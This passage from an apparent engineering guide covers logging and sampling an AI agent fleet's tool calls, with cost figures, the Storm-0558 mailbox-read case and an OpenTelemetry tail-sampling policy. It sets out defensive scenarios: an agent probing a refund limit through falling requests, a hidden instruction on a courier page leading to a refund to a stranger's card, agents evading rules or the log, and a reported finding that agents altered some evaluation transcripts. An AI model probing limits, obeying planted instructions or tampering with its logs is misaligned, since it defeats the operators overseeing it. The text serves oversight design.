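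Another objection is that a stuck agent can flood the log. If an agent repeats a refused request 10,000 times, the full records take up 200 MB. That is still cheap to store, but it makes the log harder to read and can cause other records to be dropped. OPA, for example, lets an operator limit how many decisions are logged per second and drops any above the limit. An attacker who controlled an agent could use a flood of trivial refusals to hide an important one.

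The solution is to record the first denial in full and count exact repeats before any logging limit applies. SELinux's diagnostic tool shows an alert count and the times the problem first and last occurred. An agent's logger can do the same for denials within one run that have the same tool, arguments, authority and rule version.

Repeated denials can be grouped into one entry only if their arguments match exactly. Suppose the agent asks for $480, $400 and $350, is denied each time, and then succeeds with $300. If the logger groups denials by rule alone, it will keep the $480 request and report two repeats. The log will lose the falling amounts, which show that the agent was searching for the limit.

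Refused requests may also contain secrets, such as a password that the agent sent to the wrong system. This is a good reason to remove the secret, but not to discard the record. OPA can erase or replace chosen fields before it uploads an event, and it lists the affected fields in the event, so a reader can see that the request contained a password without seeing the password. This works well for structured arguments, but much less well for free text, where a secret could be anywhere.

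The logger should compare the original requests for repeats before it erases any passwords. If an agent tries 50 different passwords and the logger erases them first, the 50 attempts will look like one attempt with 49 repeats. The logger can also replace each password with a keyed digest, a code computed with a secret key, so that a reader can tell whether two passwords were the same but can't recover either. OPA's masking rules could do this, though according to its documentation, cryptographic operations in those rules may slow the system down.

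Counting repeats also allows alerts on rates. The alerts should track each rule separately, because a serious change can be hard to see in the total. If a rule that normally blocks two requests a day blocks 40, the fleet's total rises by less than 1%, but that rule's rate is 20 times its usual level. Counting the affected runs as well as the requests helps distinguish one stuck agent from a problem across the fleet.

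Some denials should alert a person the first time they happen, such as when an agent tries to give itself administrator rights. Anthropic's classifier for catching escape attempts goes further and ends the task, so the agent can't try another way.

A sudden drop in denials also needs attention. If a rule that refuses 200 requests a day stops refusing any, an engineer may have fixed the cause, somebody may have turned the rule off, or the agents may have found a way around it.

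## Choosing what to keep of routine reads

Routine reads account for 750,000 of the fleet's million daily calls, so logging less of them saves the most storage. The usual compromise is to keep metadata for every read and the full content of a random sample. If the sample is 5% of routine reads and all non-routine calls are logged in full, the fleet's log comes to about 6.1 GB a day, compared with 20 GB for full capture.

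| Part of the log | Records per day | MB per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full records of all other calls | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| Metadata records of all routine reads | 750,000 | 375 |
| Full records of 5% of routine reads | 37,500 | 750 |
| Total | | 6,125 |

The four-tier scheme needed only 2.2 GB because it also samples reversible writes and leaves out the content of sensitive reads. Here the operator keeps both in full and samples only routine reads. On Amazon's standard storage, this saves only about $10 in the first month compared with full capture.

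The exact rate matters little for storage. Lowering it from 5% to 1% would save another 0.6 GB a day, and raising it to 10% would add 0.75 GB.

For the other 95% of routine reads, the log doesn't show what the page said when the agent read it. The shop can probably recover an old version of its own returns page, but a courier's or supplier's page may have changed since then.

The compromise depends on reads being mostly harmless. A read changes nothing by itself, but a thief can steal data just by reading it, and an agent may act on what it reads.

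### The mailbox reads that exposed Storm-0558

In May 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. US investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, found that the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

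The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens, the digital passes that show a server a user has logged in. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but hadn't. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens made it work for business and government mailboxes too. The group could use forged tokens to open almost any mailbox on the service. When the inquiry ended, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key.

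Exchange Online accepted the forged tokens, so a log of denied requests would not have revealed the intrusion. A log of changes would not have revealed it either, because the group was only copying mail.

The State Department discovered the intrusion through a log of reads. On June 15, its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems, and the next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used `MailItemsAccessed`, a log of access to mailboxes. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reports that an application that didn't normally read mail in that environment was doing so. The two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed this. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal,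 but State's analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

At the time, Microsoft provided this log only to customers on a premium plan. State had bought one, but few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft switched the log on for the Commerce Department after the intrusion, but couldn't provide records of earlier reads because it hadn't collected them. It first told Commerce that the group had taken data on June 21, but audit logs it provided later showed access from June 6. British investigators couldn't verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims also lacked the log.

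The case supports keeping metadata for every read. According to Microsoft's documentation, a record of an individual read identifies the message by an ID and doesn't include its text. It also shows the account, client and network address. This metadata was enough to raise the alarm. A random 5% of the read records would probably have been enough too, since it would have covered about 3,000 of the 60,000 emails. But State would then have had no record of which other emails the group had taken.

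The four-tier scheme classes opening someone's mailbox as a sensitive read and already keeps metadata and an item ID for each sensitive read. The same reasoning applies to routine reads, because a pattern of reads can be unusual even if each read looks ordinary. A rule for the fleet could send an alert when an agent opens a kind of item it has never opened before.

Even this log has gaps. When a desktop email program downloads a whole folder, Microsoft logs only the folder, so investigators have to assume that the intruder has every message in it. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) also describes a cap under which Microsoft could stop logging reads of a mailbox for 24 hours if it had generated more than 1,000 of these records in less than 24 hours. Fewer than 1% of mailboxes reached the cap, but an intruder could have reached it deliberately and then read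 more messages without those reads being logged. Microsoft's current documentation doesn't mention the cap. If an agent's logger can't keep up, it should still count reads, even if it has to drop the details.

Organisations also had to analyse the log to benefit from it. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few did so in detail, and that the log's volume would make this difficult for smaller ones. State Department staff drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access when they wrote their rules.

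In July 2023, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that standard customers would get detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. It also raised their default retention from 90 to 180 days. Microsoft finished the rollout in June 2024, according to CISA. The inquiry went further and recommended that all cloud providers log every access to customers' business data, at no extra charge, and keep the records for at least six months.

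### Instructions that arrive in a read

Reads can also cause harm by changing what an agent does next. In an indirect prompt injection, as Google describes it, an AI system processes a website, email or document containing malicious instructions and may follow them instead of the user's. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) summarises two such campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which hidden text on websites led agents to make unauthorised payments.

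Suppose a customer asks the shop where a replacement coffee machine is, and the support agent opens a courier's tracking page. A hidden line on the page tells agents to refund the order to a different card. Six calls later, the agent requests the refund, and the payment system pays it because the amount is under the limit. The log contains a full record of the refund but has only a 5% chance of containing the text of the tracking page. Without that text, an investigator could see that the agent sent money to a stranger but not why.

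A full record is supposed to include the context the model was given. A logger that stores each message only once does this by pointing to earlier records. If the logger has discarded the content of the tracking page, any full record that points to it will be missing that part of the context.

The hidden line may also come several steps before the payment. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a malicious instruction in a retrieved document that passes through several reasoning steps before it triggers a harmful tool call. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) argues that investigators need to find the function call that first brought the malicious content into the application, whereas existing methods identify a faulty agent, a faulty state or a later tool call. If the shop corrects the refund without finding that entry point, the next agent that opens the tracking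 page may make the same mistake.

Software can help with this search if the text still exists. *TracLLM* (2025) starts from a wrong answer and looks for the passages in the model's context that led to it. *AttnTrace* (2025) does the same for an agent's malicious actions. It was tested on a healthcare agent that retrieved 50 texts at a time from a memory containing three planted malicious texts, and it identified the malicious ones with high precision and recall. A logger that kept a random 5% of the texts would have had only a 14% chance of keeping at least one of the three.

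*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why keeping only the reads that obviously influenced an action, such as those whose words reappear in it, would miss others that also influenced it. Agents paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so the wording can change completely while the harmful intent survives. A text can also trigger an action without any of its content appearing in the tool call, as when an instruction tells the agent to run a certain tool whenever an email contains the word "urgent".

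### Keeping the reads behind an action

The remedy is to keep every read in full when a run contains a high-impact action or a denial. This extends the rule of recording everything after a denial so that it also covers the calls before the denial and runs with high-impact actions. The system has to hold each read until it knows what the agent did next.

The fleet logs 8,000 high-impact actions and 5,000 denials a day, so the rule affects at most 13,000 of its 50,000 runs. At an average of 15 routine reads per run, that is 195,000 reads, or 3.9 GB. The logger samples the other 555,000 reads at 5%, which takes up 0.56 GB instead of 0.75 GB. The daily log therefore grows from 6.1 GB to about 9.8 GB.

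The number of runs is probably an overestimate, because some runs, like the coffee machine run, contain several of these events. But such runs may be longer than average and contain more reads.

| Policy | GB per day | High-impact actions recorded in full | Chance that a given routine read before one is recorded in full |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full capture | 20.0 | 8,000 | 100% |
| Only routine reads sampled, at 5% | 6.1 | 8,000 | 5% |
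| The same, plus all reads in affected runs | 9.8 | 8,000 | 100% |
| Uniform sample of calls, metadata for the rest | 9.8 | about 3,800 | 48% |

With the same amount of storage, a uniform sample would keep only about half of the high-impact actions. The chance of it keeping both a particular refund and the page that prompted it would be 23%. The figures for the targeted policies assume that the logger correctly classifies every high-impact action. If it misclassifies a refund as a routine read, the operator may lose both the refund's full record and the reads that led to it.

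Sensitive reads can carry instructions too, since customers write part of the text in an order or a support ticket. The 9.8 GB includes the full content of these reads. An operator who leaves that content out for privacy saves about 1 GB a day and can often recover the text from the item ID if the order system keeps old versions.

The rule doesn't help when the instruction came from an earlier run. *Ghost in the Agent* describes an agent that stores a malicious instruction in its memory and acts on it during a later, apparently harmless task. The later run's log would contain the memory entry but not the page it came from. The operator can have the agent's software label every memory entry with the ID of the run that wrote it, and can keep the reads of any run that writes to long-term memory. Keeping the reads of 1,000 additional runs a day for this reason would add 0.3 GB. When a subagent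 takes a high-impact action, the logger should also keep the reads of the agent that gave it the task.

Once investigators find a poisoned page, they need to know which other runs read it. The web address in the metadata helps, but the page may have changed between visits. Adding a 32-byte digest of the returned text to each metadata record would let them find every run that received exactly the same text, and would take up 24 MB a day. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influenced an agent, suggests using such records to quarantine contaminated evidence and invalidate old memory entries.

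### Estimating totals from unequal rates

If a log uses different sampling rates, an analyst who simply counts its records will get a distorted picture of the fleet. To correct this, the analyst can weight each record by one over its sampling rate, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A read kept at a 5% rate then counts as 20 reads, and a refund kept at 100% counts as one.

Suppose the operator uses the 5% scheme without the extra reads from affected runs, and checks one day's full records for calls with a wrong argument.

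| Group | Full records | Wrong calls found | Weight | Estimated wrong calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine reads | 37,500 | 375 | 20 | 7,500 |
| All other calls | 250,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Total | 287,500 | 10,375 | | 17,500 |

Without weights, the error rate appears to be 10,375 out of 287,500, or 3.6%. The weighted estimate is 17,500 out of a million, or 1.75%. The unweighted figure is about twice as high because the log has a full record of every call in the group with more errors.

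The weighted estimate is unbiased, so it would be right on average over many repeated samples, but any one estimate can be wrong. If the sampler decides on each call independently, a wrong call kept at rate r adds 1/r − 1 to the variance of the estimated total. That is 0 for a call that is always kept, 19 at a 5% rate and 99 at a 1% rate. With 7,500 wrong reads sampled at 5%, the variance is 142,500 and the standard error, its square root, is about 377. The 95% range is therefore roughly 16,750 to 18,250. At a 1% rate, it would be more than twice as wide.

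High weights make estimates of rare events unreliable. If a fault affects ten routine reads a day, a 5% sample gives an estimate of zero on 60% of days and 20, 40 or more on the others.

Each record's weight must be based on the sampling rate that applied to it. When the operator keeps all reads in runs with a refund or a denial, those reads have a rate of 100% and a weight of 1. An analyst who gave them a weight of 20 because they are routine reads would count 195,000 reads as 3.9 million. The logger should therefore store the sampling rate with every record.

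Ertl allows the sampling rate to depend on anything about the call or its run except the random draw. It is therefore fine to keep a run's reads because the run contained a refund, but keeping them because the sampler randomly selected one of the run's other calls would make the stored rate wrong.

No tier should have a sampling rate of zero, because no weight can make up for records that don't exist. To protect privacy, the four-tier scheme keeps none of the content of sensitive reads, so the operator can count those reads but can't tell how often an agent opened the wrong customer's order. Keeping 1 in 1,000 in full, with tight restrictions on access, would give reviewers 50 records a day, or 1,500 a month. If none of the 1,500 showed this mistake, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at 0.2%.

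### Dividing a fixed budget between groups

An operator who can afford a certain number of full records can often get a better estimate by spreading them unevenly. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives each group a share of the records in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. For a budget of n records, group h gets

n × N_h S_h / Σ N_i S_i

records, where N_h is the number of calls in the group, S_h is their standard deviation, and the sum covers all the groups. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a call has an error, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of calls with an error. A group needs more records if it is large or if its calls differ a lot from one another.

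Suppose the fleet's 7,500 wrong reads are spread unevenly. Agents make 600,000 reads of the shop's own pages, of which 0.25% are wrong, and 150,000 reads of outside websites, of which 4% are wrong. The budget allows 37,500 full records.

| Group | Standard deviation | Records at equal rates | Records under Neyman allocation | Neyman rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shop's own pages | 0.050 | 30,000 | 18,900 | 3.2% |
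| Outside websites | 0.196 | 7,500 | 18,600 | 12.4% |

Neyman allocation reduces the standard error of the estimated total from about 377 to about 297. With equal sampling rates, the operator would need about 58,600 records to get the same precision. If records from outside websites cost more because they are larger, the operator can also divide each group's weight (its size times its standard deviation) by the square root of its cost per record. A group whose records cost four times as much would then get half the weight.

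Neyman allocation is designed for estimating totals, so it is the wrong way to decide how many refunds to record. If the 8,000 high-impact actions had a 5% error rate and shared this budget with the routine reads, the formula would assign them only about 1,100 records. The operator should first set aside the records needed for full capture, then use the formula only for the groups it intends to sample.

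The formula also depends on error rates that the operator can only estimate from earlier samples. If last month's sample contained no errors from a group, that group's estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula allocates it no records. The operator would then never discover that errors had started to occur there. A minimum sampling rate for every group, such as 1%, prevents this.

### Sampling by run or by call

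The operator still has to choose whether to sample each read separately or all the reads in a run together. Sampling reads separately gives more precise counts, while sampling by run keeps complete sequences. With 15 routine reads in a run and a correlation of 0.1 between them, sampling by run makes the standard error about 55% larger.

Ertl describes a method that keeps related calls together even when they have different sampling rates. The system draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each run and keeps a call if the number is below that call's rate. Suppose routine reads have a rate of 5% and reversible writes a rate of 20%. The system keeps all of the run's reads and writes if the number is 0.03, only the writes if it is 0.12, and neither if it is 0.5.

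The chance of keeping a whole run is then the lowest sampling rate of any call in it, which is 5% here. If each call had a separate draw, the chance of keeping both a given read and a given write would be only 1%.

Each record still needs its own weight. For example, in a run with one write and one read, the sampler keeps both calls 5% of the time, only the write 15%, and neither 80%. With weights of 5 for the write and 20 for the read, the estimated number of calls is 25, 5 or 0. The average is 0.05 × 25 + 0.15 × 5 = 2, which is correct. If an analyst gave both calls a weight of 20 whenever they appeared together, the average would be 2.75.

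Some questions involve both calls, such as how many runs opened the returns page and also added a note to a ticket. For these, the weight is one over the lower of the two sampling rates, or 20. If each call had its own random draw, the weight would be 100 and the estimate would vary much more.

Ertl also recommends limiting the rates to 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The weights are then whole numbers, and one byte is enough to store the rate. The Neyman rates in the example are very close to 1/32 and 1/8, so rounding them would make almost no difference.

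For this fleet, sampling routine reads by run is better than sampling each call separately, because the metadata already gives exact counts of everything except content. A 5% sample of the roughly 37,000 daily runs without a high-impact action or a denial would keep the reads from about 1,850 runs a day, which engineers could compare with the runs that went wrong. An operator who also wants the precision of per-call sampling could raise the rate to about 12%, which would add 0.8 GB a day.

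## Building the pipeline that decides what to keep

Once the operator has chosen the tiers and their sampling rates, software has to apply them. It has to hold each record until it decides whether to keep it, and it can base that decision only on the information that has arrived by then. With agents, the hard part is choosing when to decide, because a run can look routine for hours before the agent does anything that matters.

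### Head, tail and retroactive sampling

With head sampling, the runtime decides whether to keep a run's trace when the run begins, usually with a random draw based on the trace ID. It attaches the decision to every later step so that all the services involved make the same choice. This uses few resources because skipped runs produce no trace data. But the decision can be based only on the agent's name and the request, so it can't account for whether the agent will pay out a refund. According to *The Benefit of Hindsight*, the open-source tracing tool Jaeger keeps 0.1% of traces by default. At that rate, the illustrative fleet would keep traces of about 50 runs a day, with about eight of its 8,000 high-impact actions.

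With tail sampling, every service sends all its spans to a collector, a program that gathers spans and passes them on to storage. The collector groups the spans by trace, waits, and applies its rules to everything that has arrived, which can include checks for an error, a refund or a long duration. The drawback is that every span crosses the network and takes up memory, even if the collector discards it.

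In retroactive sampling, each machine writes all its records to its own memory and overwrites the oldest ones when the memory is full. When software on any machine detects a symptom, such as an error, it fires a trigger. A coordinator then follows pointers stored on each machine the request passed through and tells those machines to send their parts of the trace. All other records stay on the machine until they are overwritten.

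| | Head | Tail | Retroactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the decision happens | in the agent's runtime | in the collector | on the machine that notices a symptom |
| When | at the start of the run | at the end, or after a fixed wait | when the symptom appears |
| Information available | the agent and the request | all spans that have arrived | the symptom |
| Buffer | almost none | every undecided trace, in the collector | recent records, on each machine |
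| Loss in a crash | selected records not yet sent | all undecided traces in memory | depends on what crashes |

Hindsight, the paper's retroactive system, keeps its buffer in memory managed by a separate helper program. If the traced application crashes, its records survive. If the helper crashes, the records are still in memory, but Hindsight has no procedure for recovering them. If the whole machine fails, the records are lost. An agent with shell access can bring down its own machine, which would also destroy the records of how it did so.

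### The Hindsight experiment

The paper compared the methods on a simulated system of 93 services, with call patterns taken from Alibaba's production traces. The test software randomly marked 1% of requests as edge cases when they finished, and each method had to deliver complete traces of those requests. The load rose to 14,000 requests a second on a cluster with 544 processor cores. Tail sampling ran in two versions, with services either sending their spans in the background or waiting for the collector to accept each one.

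| Method | Edge cases captured in full | Loss of peak throughput | Highest network traffic |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Head, 1% | about 1% | almost none | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail, in the background | about 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Tail, with waiting | at best 47 a second, out of about 60 | 42% | 72 MB/s |
| Retroactive | 99% to 100% at every load | under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

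Tail sampling worked well until the collector fell behind and the services dropped spans they couldn't send. As a result, 98.8% of the traces that background tail sampling captured at peak load were incomplete, and it delivered slightly fewer complete edge cases than a 1% head sample.

Hindsight also limited how much each trigger could collect, so when a faulty trigger fired on half of all requests, two rarer triggers still got nearly all their traces. An agent's logger needs the same limits, or one badly written denial rule could prevent other rules from collecting their traces.

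The experiment tested microservices, though, so its results only partly apply to agents. The test software flagged which requests were edge cases, so none of the methods had to detect them. If an agent refunds the wrong amount, the request usually returns a success code and would not set off a trigger unless someone had written a rule for it.

The fleet also produces far less data than some of the Hindsight tests, which wrote over 200 MB a second on one machine. It starts a run every 1.7 seconds and produces about 0.23 MB of full records a second. A single collector could probably take in all of that, so the main worry for agents is the waiting time rather than the overload that ruined tail sampling in the experiment.

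### Long runs and the 30-second wait

Nobody can be sure when a trace is complete, because another span may always arrive. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), the documentation for a widely available tail sampler, gives a default wait of 30 seconds. That is suitable for a web request, but an average run in the fleet calls a model 21 times and can easily take longer. The runs in Anthropic's 2026 incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

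Suppose the support agent first requests the coffee machine refund 40 seconds into the run. When the 30 seconds are up, the collector has received only the record of a customer's order being opened, so it treats the run as routine and most likely drops it. The blocked $480 request, the $240 refund and the email all arrive later, and the processor applies the existing decision to late spans. The collector therefore discards all three, even though the operator's policy is to keep every refund and every denial.

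By default, the processor stores its decisions for the latest 50,000 traces, which covers a full day of runs for this fleet. Once a decision is dropped, the collector treats further spans from the same run as a new trace, waits 30 seconds and decides again. A 34-hour run could therefore lose its first day and keep a fragment of the rest. An optional cache keeps decisions for longer, including mistaken ones.

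One remedy is to wait longer before deciding. Holding 34 hours of the fleet's records takes about 28 GB (20 GB × 34/24), which fits in the memory of one large server. But those records contain about 71,000 traces, more than the default limit of 50,000. Unless the operator raises the limit, the processor evicts the oldest traces before deciding whether to keep them. If the collector crashes, it also loses up to 34 hours of undecided records from the whole fleet.

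Most of that buffer is unnecessary because most runs finish much sooner. The top span of a trace normally arrives when the run ends, so the processor can decide as soon as it receives that span. If the average run took ten minutes, about 350 runs would be in progress at any time, and their records so far would take up only about 70 MB. A 34-hour run with 2,000 tool calls would add 40 MB. The long wait then applies only to long runs and to runs whose top span never arrives because the agent crashed.

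### An OpenTelemetry policy for the tiers

The following configuration uses settings documented for version 0.152.0, from May 2026. The agent's logger must already have labelled each tool call with a tier, in an attribute we call `log.tier`.

```yaml
processors:
  tail_sampling:
    decision_wait: 36h                      # limit for runs that never report an end
    decision_wait_after_root_received: 30s  # otherwise decide soon after the run ends
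    num_traces: 100000                      # 36 hours of runs is 75,000
    decision_cache:                         # apply the same decision to late spans
      sampled_cache_size: 1000000
      non_sampled_cache_size: 1000000
    policies:
      # High-impact actions, denials and unclassified calls: keep the whole run
      - name: full-capture
        type: string_attribute
        string_attribute: {key: log.tier, values: [full]}
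      # Reversible writes: keep 20% of the runs that contain one
      - name: reversible-writes
        type: and
        and:
          and_sub_policy:
            - name: has-write
              type: string_attribute
              string_attribute: {key: log.tier, values: [write]}
            - name: one-in-five
              type: probabilistic
              probabilistic: {sampling_percentage: 20}
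      # Everything else: keep 5% of runs
      - name: baseline
        type: probabilistic
        probabilistic: {sampling_percentage: 5}
```

The processor keeps a trace if it matches any of these policies, so their order doesn't matter. A `drop` policy would override all of them. If an engineer added one to filter out noisy health checks, a single health check inside a run could cause the processor to discard the record of a refund.

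With the same settings, the pipeline checks both percentages against one random draw per run, as in Ertl's method, so a run with a reversible write has a 20% chance of being kept, rather than the 24% it would have with separate draws.

The configuration only approximates the tiers, because the processor keeps or drops whole traces. It samples each run at the highest rate set for any call in it. The fleet's average run has three or four reversible writes, so the processor would sample nearly all the otherwise routine runs at 20%, along with their reads. That adds about 7,400 runs a day to the roughly 13,000 with a high-impact action or a denial, for roughly 8 GB of full records, compared with 2.2 GB under the four-tier scheme. But the operator gets complete runs, including the reads that came before each refund.

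The operator has to handle several things outside this policy:

- The logger must label every call it can't classify as `full`. A call with no label would fall under the 5% rule.
- Another processor has to remove the content of sensitive reads before the spans reach the sampler, which can't edit them.
- A dropped trace leaves no metadata behind. To keep metadata for every call, the operator needs a second pipeline that strips the content from all spans and has no sampler.
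- All the spans of a trace must reach the same collector. A fleet too large for one collector needs a layer in front that routes spans by trace ID.

A tail sampler decides whether to keep each trace separately, so it can save a subagent's trace without the parent's. If a subagent has its own trace ID and pays out a refund, the collector keeps the subagent's trace but may drop the parent's, which could contain the web page that prompted the payment. Running subagents under the parent's trace ID avoids this. Hindsight instead lets a trigger specify other traces to save. In a test on a file system, a slow request triggered the capture of the ten requests before it, including the resource-intensive one that had blocked the queue.

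### Early triggers, local buffers and short-lived storage

In `span-ingest` mode, the processor checks each batch of spans on arrival and keeps the trace as soon as a policy matches, so it can detect a refund before the run ends. An important run then leaves the collector's memory early, and a crash loses less of it. However, the processor never goes back to earlier batches, so it could miss a match for a rule such as "the agent read private data and later contacted an unknown website" if the two events arrived in different batches. The agent's runtime would have to track that combination and put a `full` label on the second call.

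Local buffers suit a fleet like this one better than a busy website. Hindsight's default 1 GB buffer holds about a minute of records, by the paper's estimate. If the fleet ran on ten machines, each would produce 2 GB a day, and the same buffer would last 12 hours. Covering 34 hours would take 2.8 GB per machine, which an operator could write to disk.

The buffer has to keep data for longer than the delay between an event and its trigger. With a 100 MB buffer, Hindsight captured over 90% of the traces when the trigger came three seconds late, but under 20% when it came 6.4 seconds late. The decline is steep because a trace becomes incomplete as soon as one machine overwrites its part. A customer complaint a week later would come too late for any buffer of this size. Agents also often run in temporary containers, so the buffer must be outside the container or it will be lost when the container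 is removed. An agent that can reach the buffer might also change it.

The simplest alternative is to store everything briefly and decide afterwards. The runtime writes each run to a file in object storage, a scheduled job reads the finished runs and copies the ones worth keeping, and the storage service deletes the rest after a few days. At Amazon's standard rate, keeping a week of the fleet's records costs about $3 a month. A collector crash loses little data. The job can also use slow methods, such as having a model read suspicious runs. If somebody finds a mistake in the rules on Thursday, the operator can correct it and rerun the job on Monday's records.

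Short-lived storage seems the best of the three options for this fleet. The pipeline would then send the runs it keeps to a searchable but more expensive service. The short-lived storage would hold a week of customers' data in full, so few people should have access to it. An operator who can't accept storing that data would do better with early triggers. OpenTelemetry is developing a way for its processor to hold traces awaiting a decision outside the collector's memory, but this was still experimental in 2026.

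### Keeping parts of a trace

Span-level sampling keeps part of every trace instead of keeping some traces whole. *Trace Sampling 2.0* argues that tail samplers save nearly all the failures but almost none of the successes, so engineers have little to compare a failure to. Its system, Autoscope, keeps the important spans of each trace and drops those an engineer can infer.

Autoscope analyses the program's source code to find functions that always run together. If every path through the program that calls function A also calls function B, and vice versa, then a span from A means that B also ran, so one span can stand for both. It also uses data from running services to find calls between them, then applies a statistical test to select the groups of spans with unusual timings.

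Timing alone would not be enough, so Autoscope also keeps enough of the surrounding spans to distinguish different kinds of request. In a train booking system, for example, two customers buy different classes of seat, and the same slow function, `createOrder()`, delays both purchases. If the sampler kept only the slow span from each trace, the two would look identical, and an engineer couldn't tell which kind of purchase had gone wrong.

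On two open-source microservice systems, Autoscope reduced the size of the traces by 81.2% and still covered 98.1% of the faulty spans. Four methods for finding the cause of a fault did 8.3% better on average with Autoscope's traces than with those from other samplers.

The method won't work for an agent's own decisions, because a model chooses each tool call and no source code guarantees that the agent opens an order before refunding it. Inferring a read that is missing from the log would mean assuming that the agent behaved properly, which is often what an investigator wants to check. The method could still work inside a tool. If `issue_refund` always makes the same six database queries, the log can keep one of them and lose very little.

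For the agent's own steps, the four-tier scheme already does something simpler by keeping metadata for every call and the content of only some.

### A separate stream for audit records

Every refund needs an audit record, but a sampler can lose one by evicting a run when memory fills up, applying an old decision to a late span, or dropping a trace that exceeds a size limit. The size limit is off by default, but if an engineer sets one to protect the collector's memory, the sampler will drop the longest runs first. The operator should therefore send a record of each high-impact action and denial through a separate stream without a sampler. For the fleet, this is 13,000 records, or 260 MB, a day.

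Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that an auditor who has only part of the evidence must still be able to tell a missing record from an action that never happened. A sampled log makes this impossible unless it keeps metadata for every action.

The system should write the audit record before a high-impact action goes ahead. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format in which each record is marked as written before, during or after the action. A log written afterwards can show that a refund happened, but not that anyone checked the $300 limit first. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the proposal requires a record before every action that changes outside data, moves money or hands work to another agent. A later record gives the outcome and refers to the first.

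Writing two records also helps after a crash. If the log shows that the agent was about to pay $240 but has no record of the result, an investigator knows to check the payment system. With only the later record, the same crash would leave no sign that the agent had tried to pay. The additional records bring the fleet's audit stream to at most 420 MB a day.

Somebody other than the agent should write the log records. Sharif lets an agent with a low level of verified identity keep its own log, but recommends an independent recorder for the rest, such as a gateway that all tool calls pass through. The recorder signs each record with a key that the agent doesn't have. The agent's account should not have permission to change or delete anything in the store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in an investigation for METR (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,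 2026) that agents had altered roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts in places, always on a small scale.

Sharif's format is a single-author draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Competing IETF drafts include *AGTP-LOG* (2026), in which the log's operator signs every statement, and an architecture for connecting an agent's actions to the intentions and permissions behind them. An operator can borrow ideas from all three now, but can't count on any one format becoming the standard.

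One of Sharif's rules conflicts with full capture. The audit record must contain digests of a call's inputs and outputs instead of the raw data, and any raw data that is kept must go into a separate store with its own access controls. This protects privacy, but an investigator can't learn from a digest alone that the agent asked for $480. The operator therefore needs both stores, linked by the record ID.

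A plain digest also doesn't hide data that is easy to guess. Anyone can compute the digest of every refund amount from $1 to $1,000 and see which one matches, so Sharif's claim that nobody can reverse a digest to recover the original data holds only for long, unpredictable text. A digest computed with a secret key, like the one suggested earlier for passwords in denial records, prevents such guessing as long as the key stays secret.

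### When the recorder fails

If the system must write a record before each refund, it also needs a rule for when it can't write one. It can let the agent continue without a record (failing open) or make the agent wait (failing closed).

If the agent keeps acting when its recorder fails (failing open), an attacker has a reason to break the recorder before misusing the agent. Stopping the agent instead (failing closed) means that an attacker, or a full disk, can halt every refund in the company. Tallam's architecture blocks an agent's action when a security control can't carry out its part of the decision. The same reasoning applies when a high-impact action can't be logged, because nobody may be able to prove later who authorised it. Blocking a lookup of the returns page because it can't be logged would be excessive.

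| Kind of call | Suggested rule when the recorder is down |
|---|---|
| High-impact action | wait and retry, then ask a person |
| Denial | keep refusing, and pause the run until the record is safe |
| Sensitive read | continue only if a local disk can store the metadata |
| Reversible write or routine read | continue, and record the gap later |

If the recorder is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month, failing closed should delay only about eight of this fleet's 8,000 daily high-impact actions on average. Waiting for a normal write should also be barely noticeable, since Tallam estimates that an agent's actions take from about 100 milliseconds to several seconds each.

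Some actions can't wait for the log, however. An agent that cancels a stolen access key could do more harm by pausing than by acting without a record. For these cases, the operator can set up a backup, either a second recorder or a protected local disk that confirms each write and forwards it later. If the backup is down too, a person can approve the action and write down why. The operator should list these exceptions in advance, because an agent that can declare its own emergencies can use them to avoid the log.

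Gaps in the log also need their own records. Sharif requires the agent to add an error record when it resumes after a crash, so that a reader doesn't mistake the missing time for a quiet period. The independent recorder would be a better choice for writing this record, since the agent may not report its own crash reliably.

### What a hash chain can't prove

Linking each record to the previous one by a digest, one of the protections mentioned at the start, produces a hash chain. In Sharif's format, the digest covers the complete previous record:

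digest stored in record N = SHA-256(record N − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data of any length into a 64-character code, called a digest. If somebody changes $480 to $240 in record 5, the record's digest no longer matches the one stored in record 6. Deleting or reordering records in the middle of the log also causes a mismatch.

This is another reason to keep samplers away from the audit stream. Every record that a sampler dropped would look like tampering.

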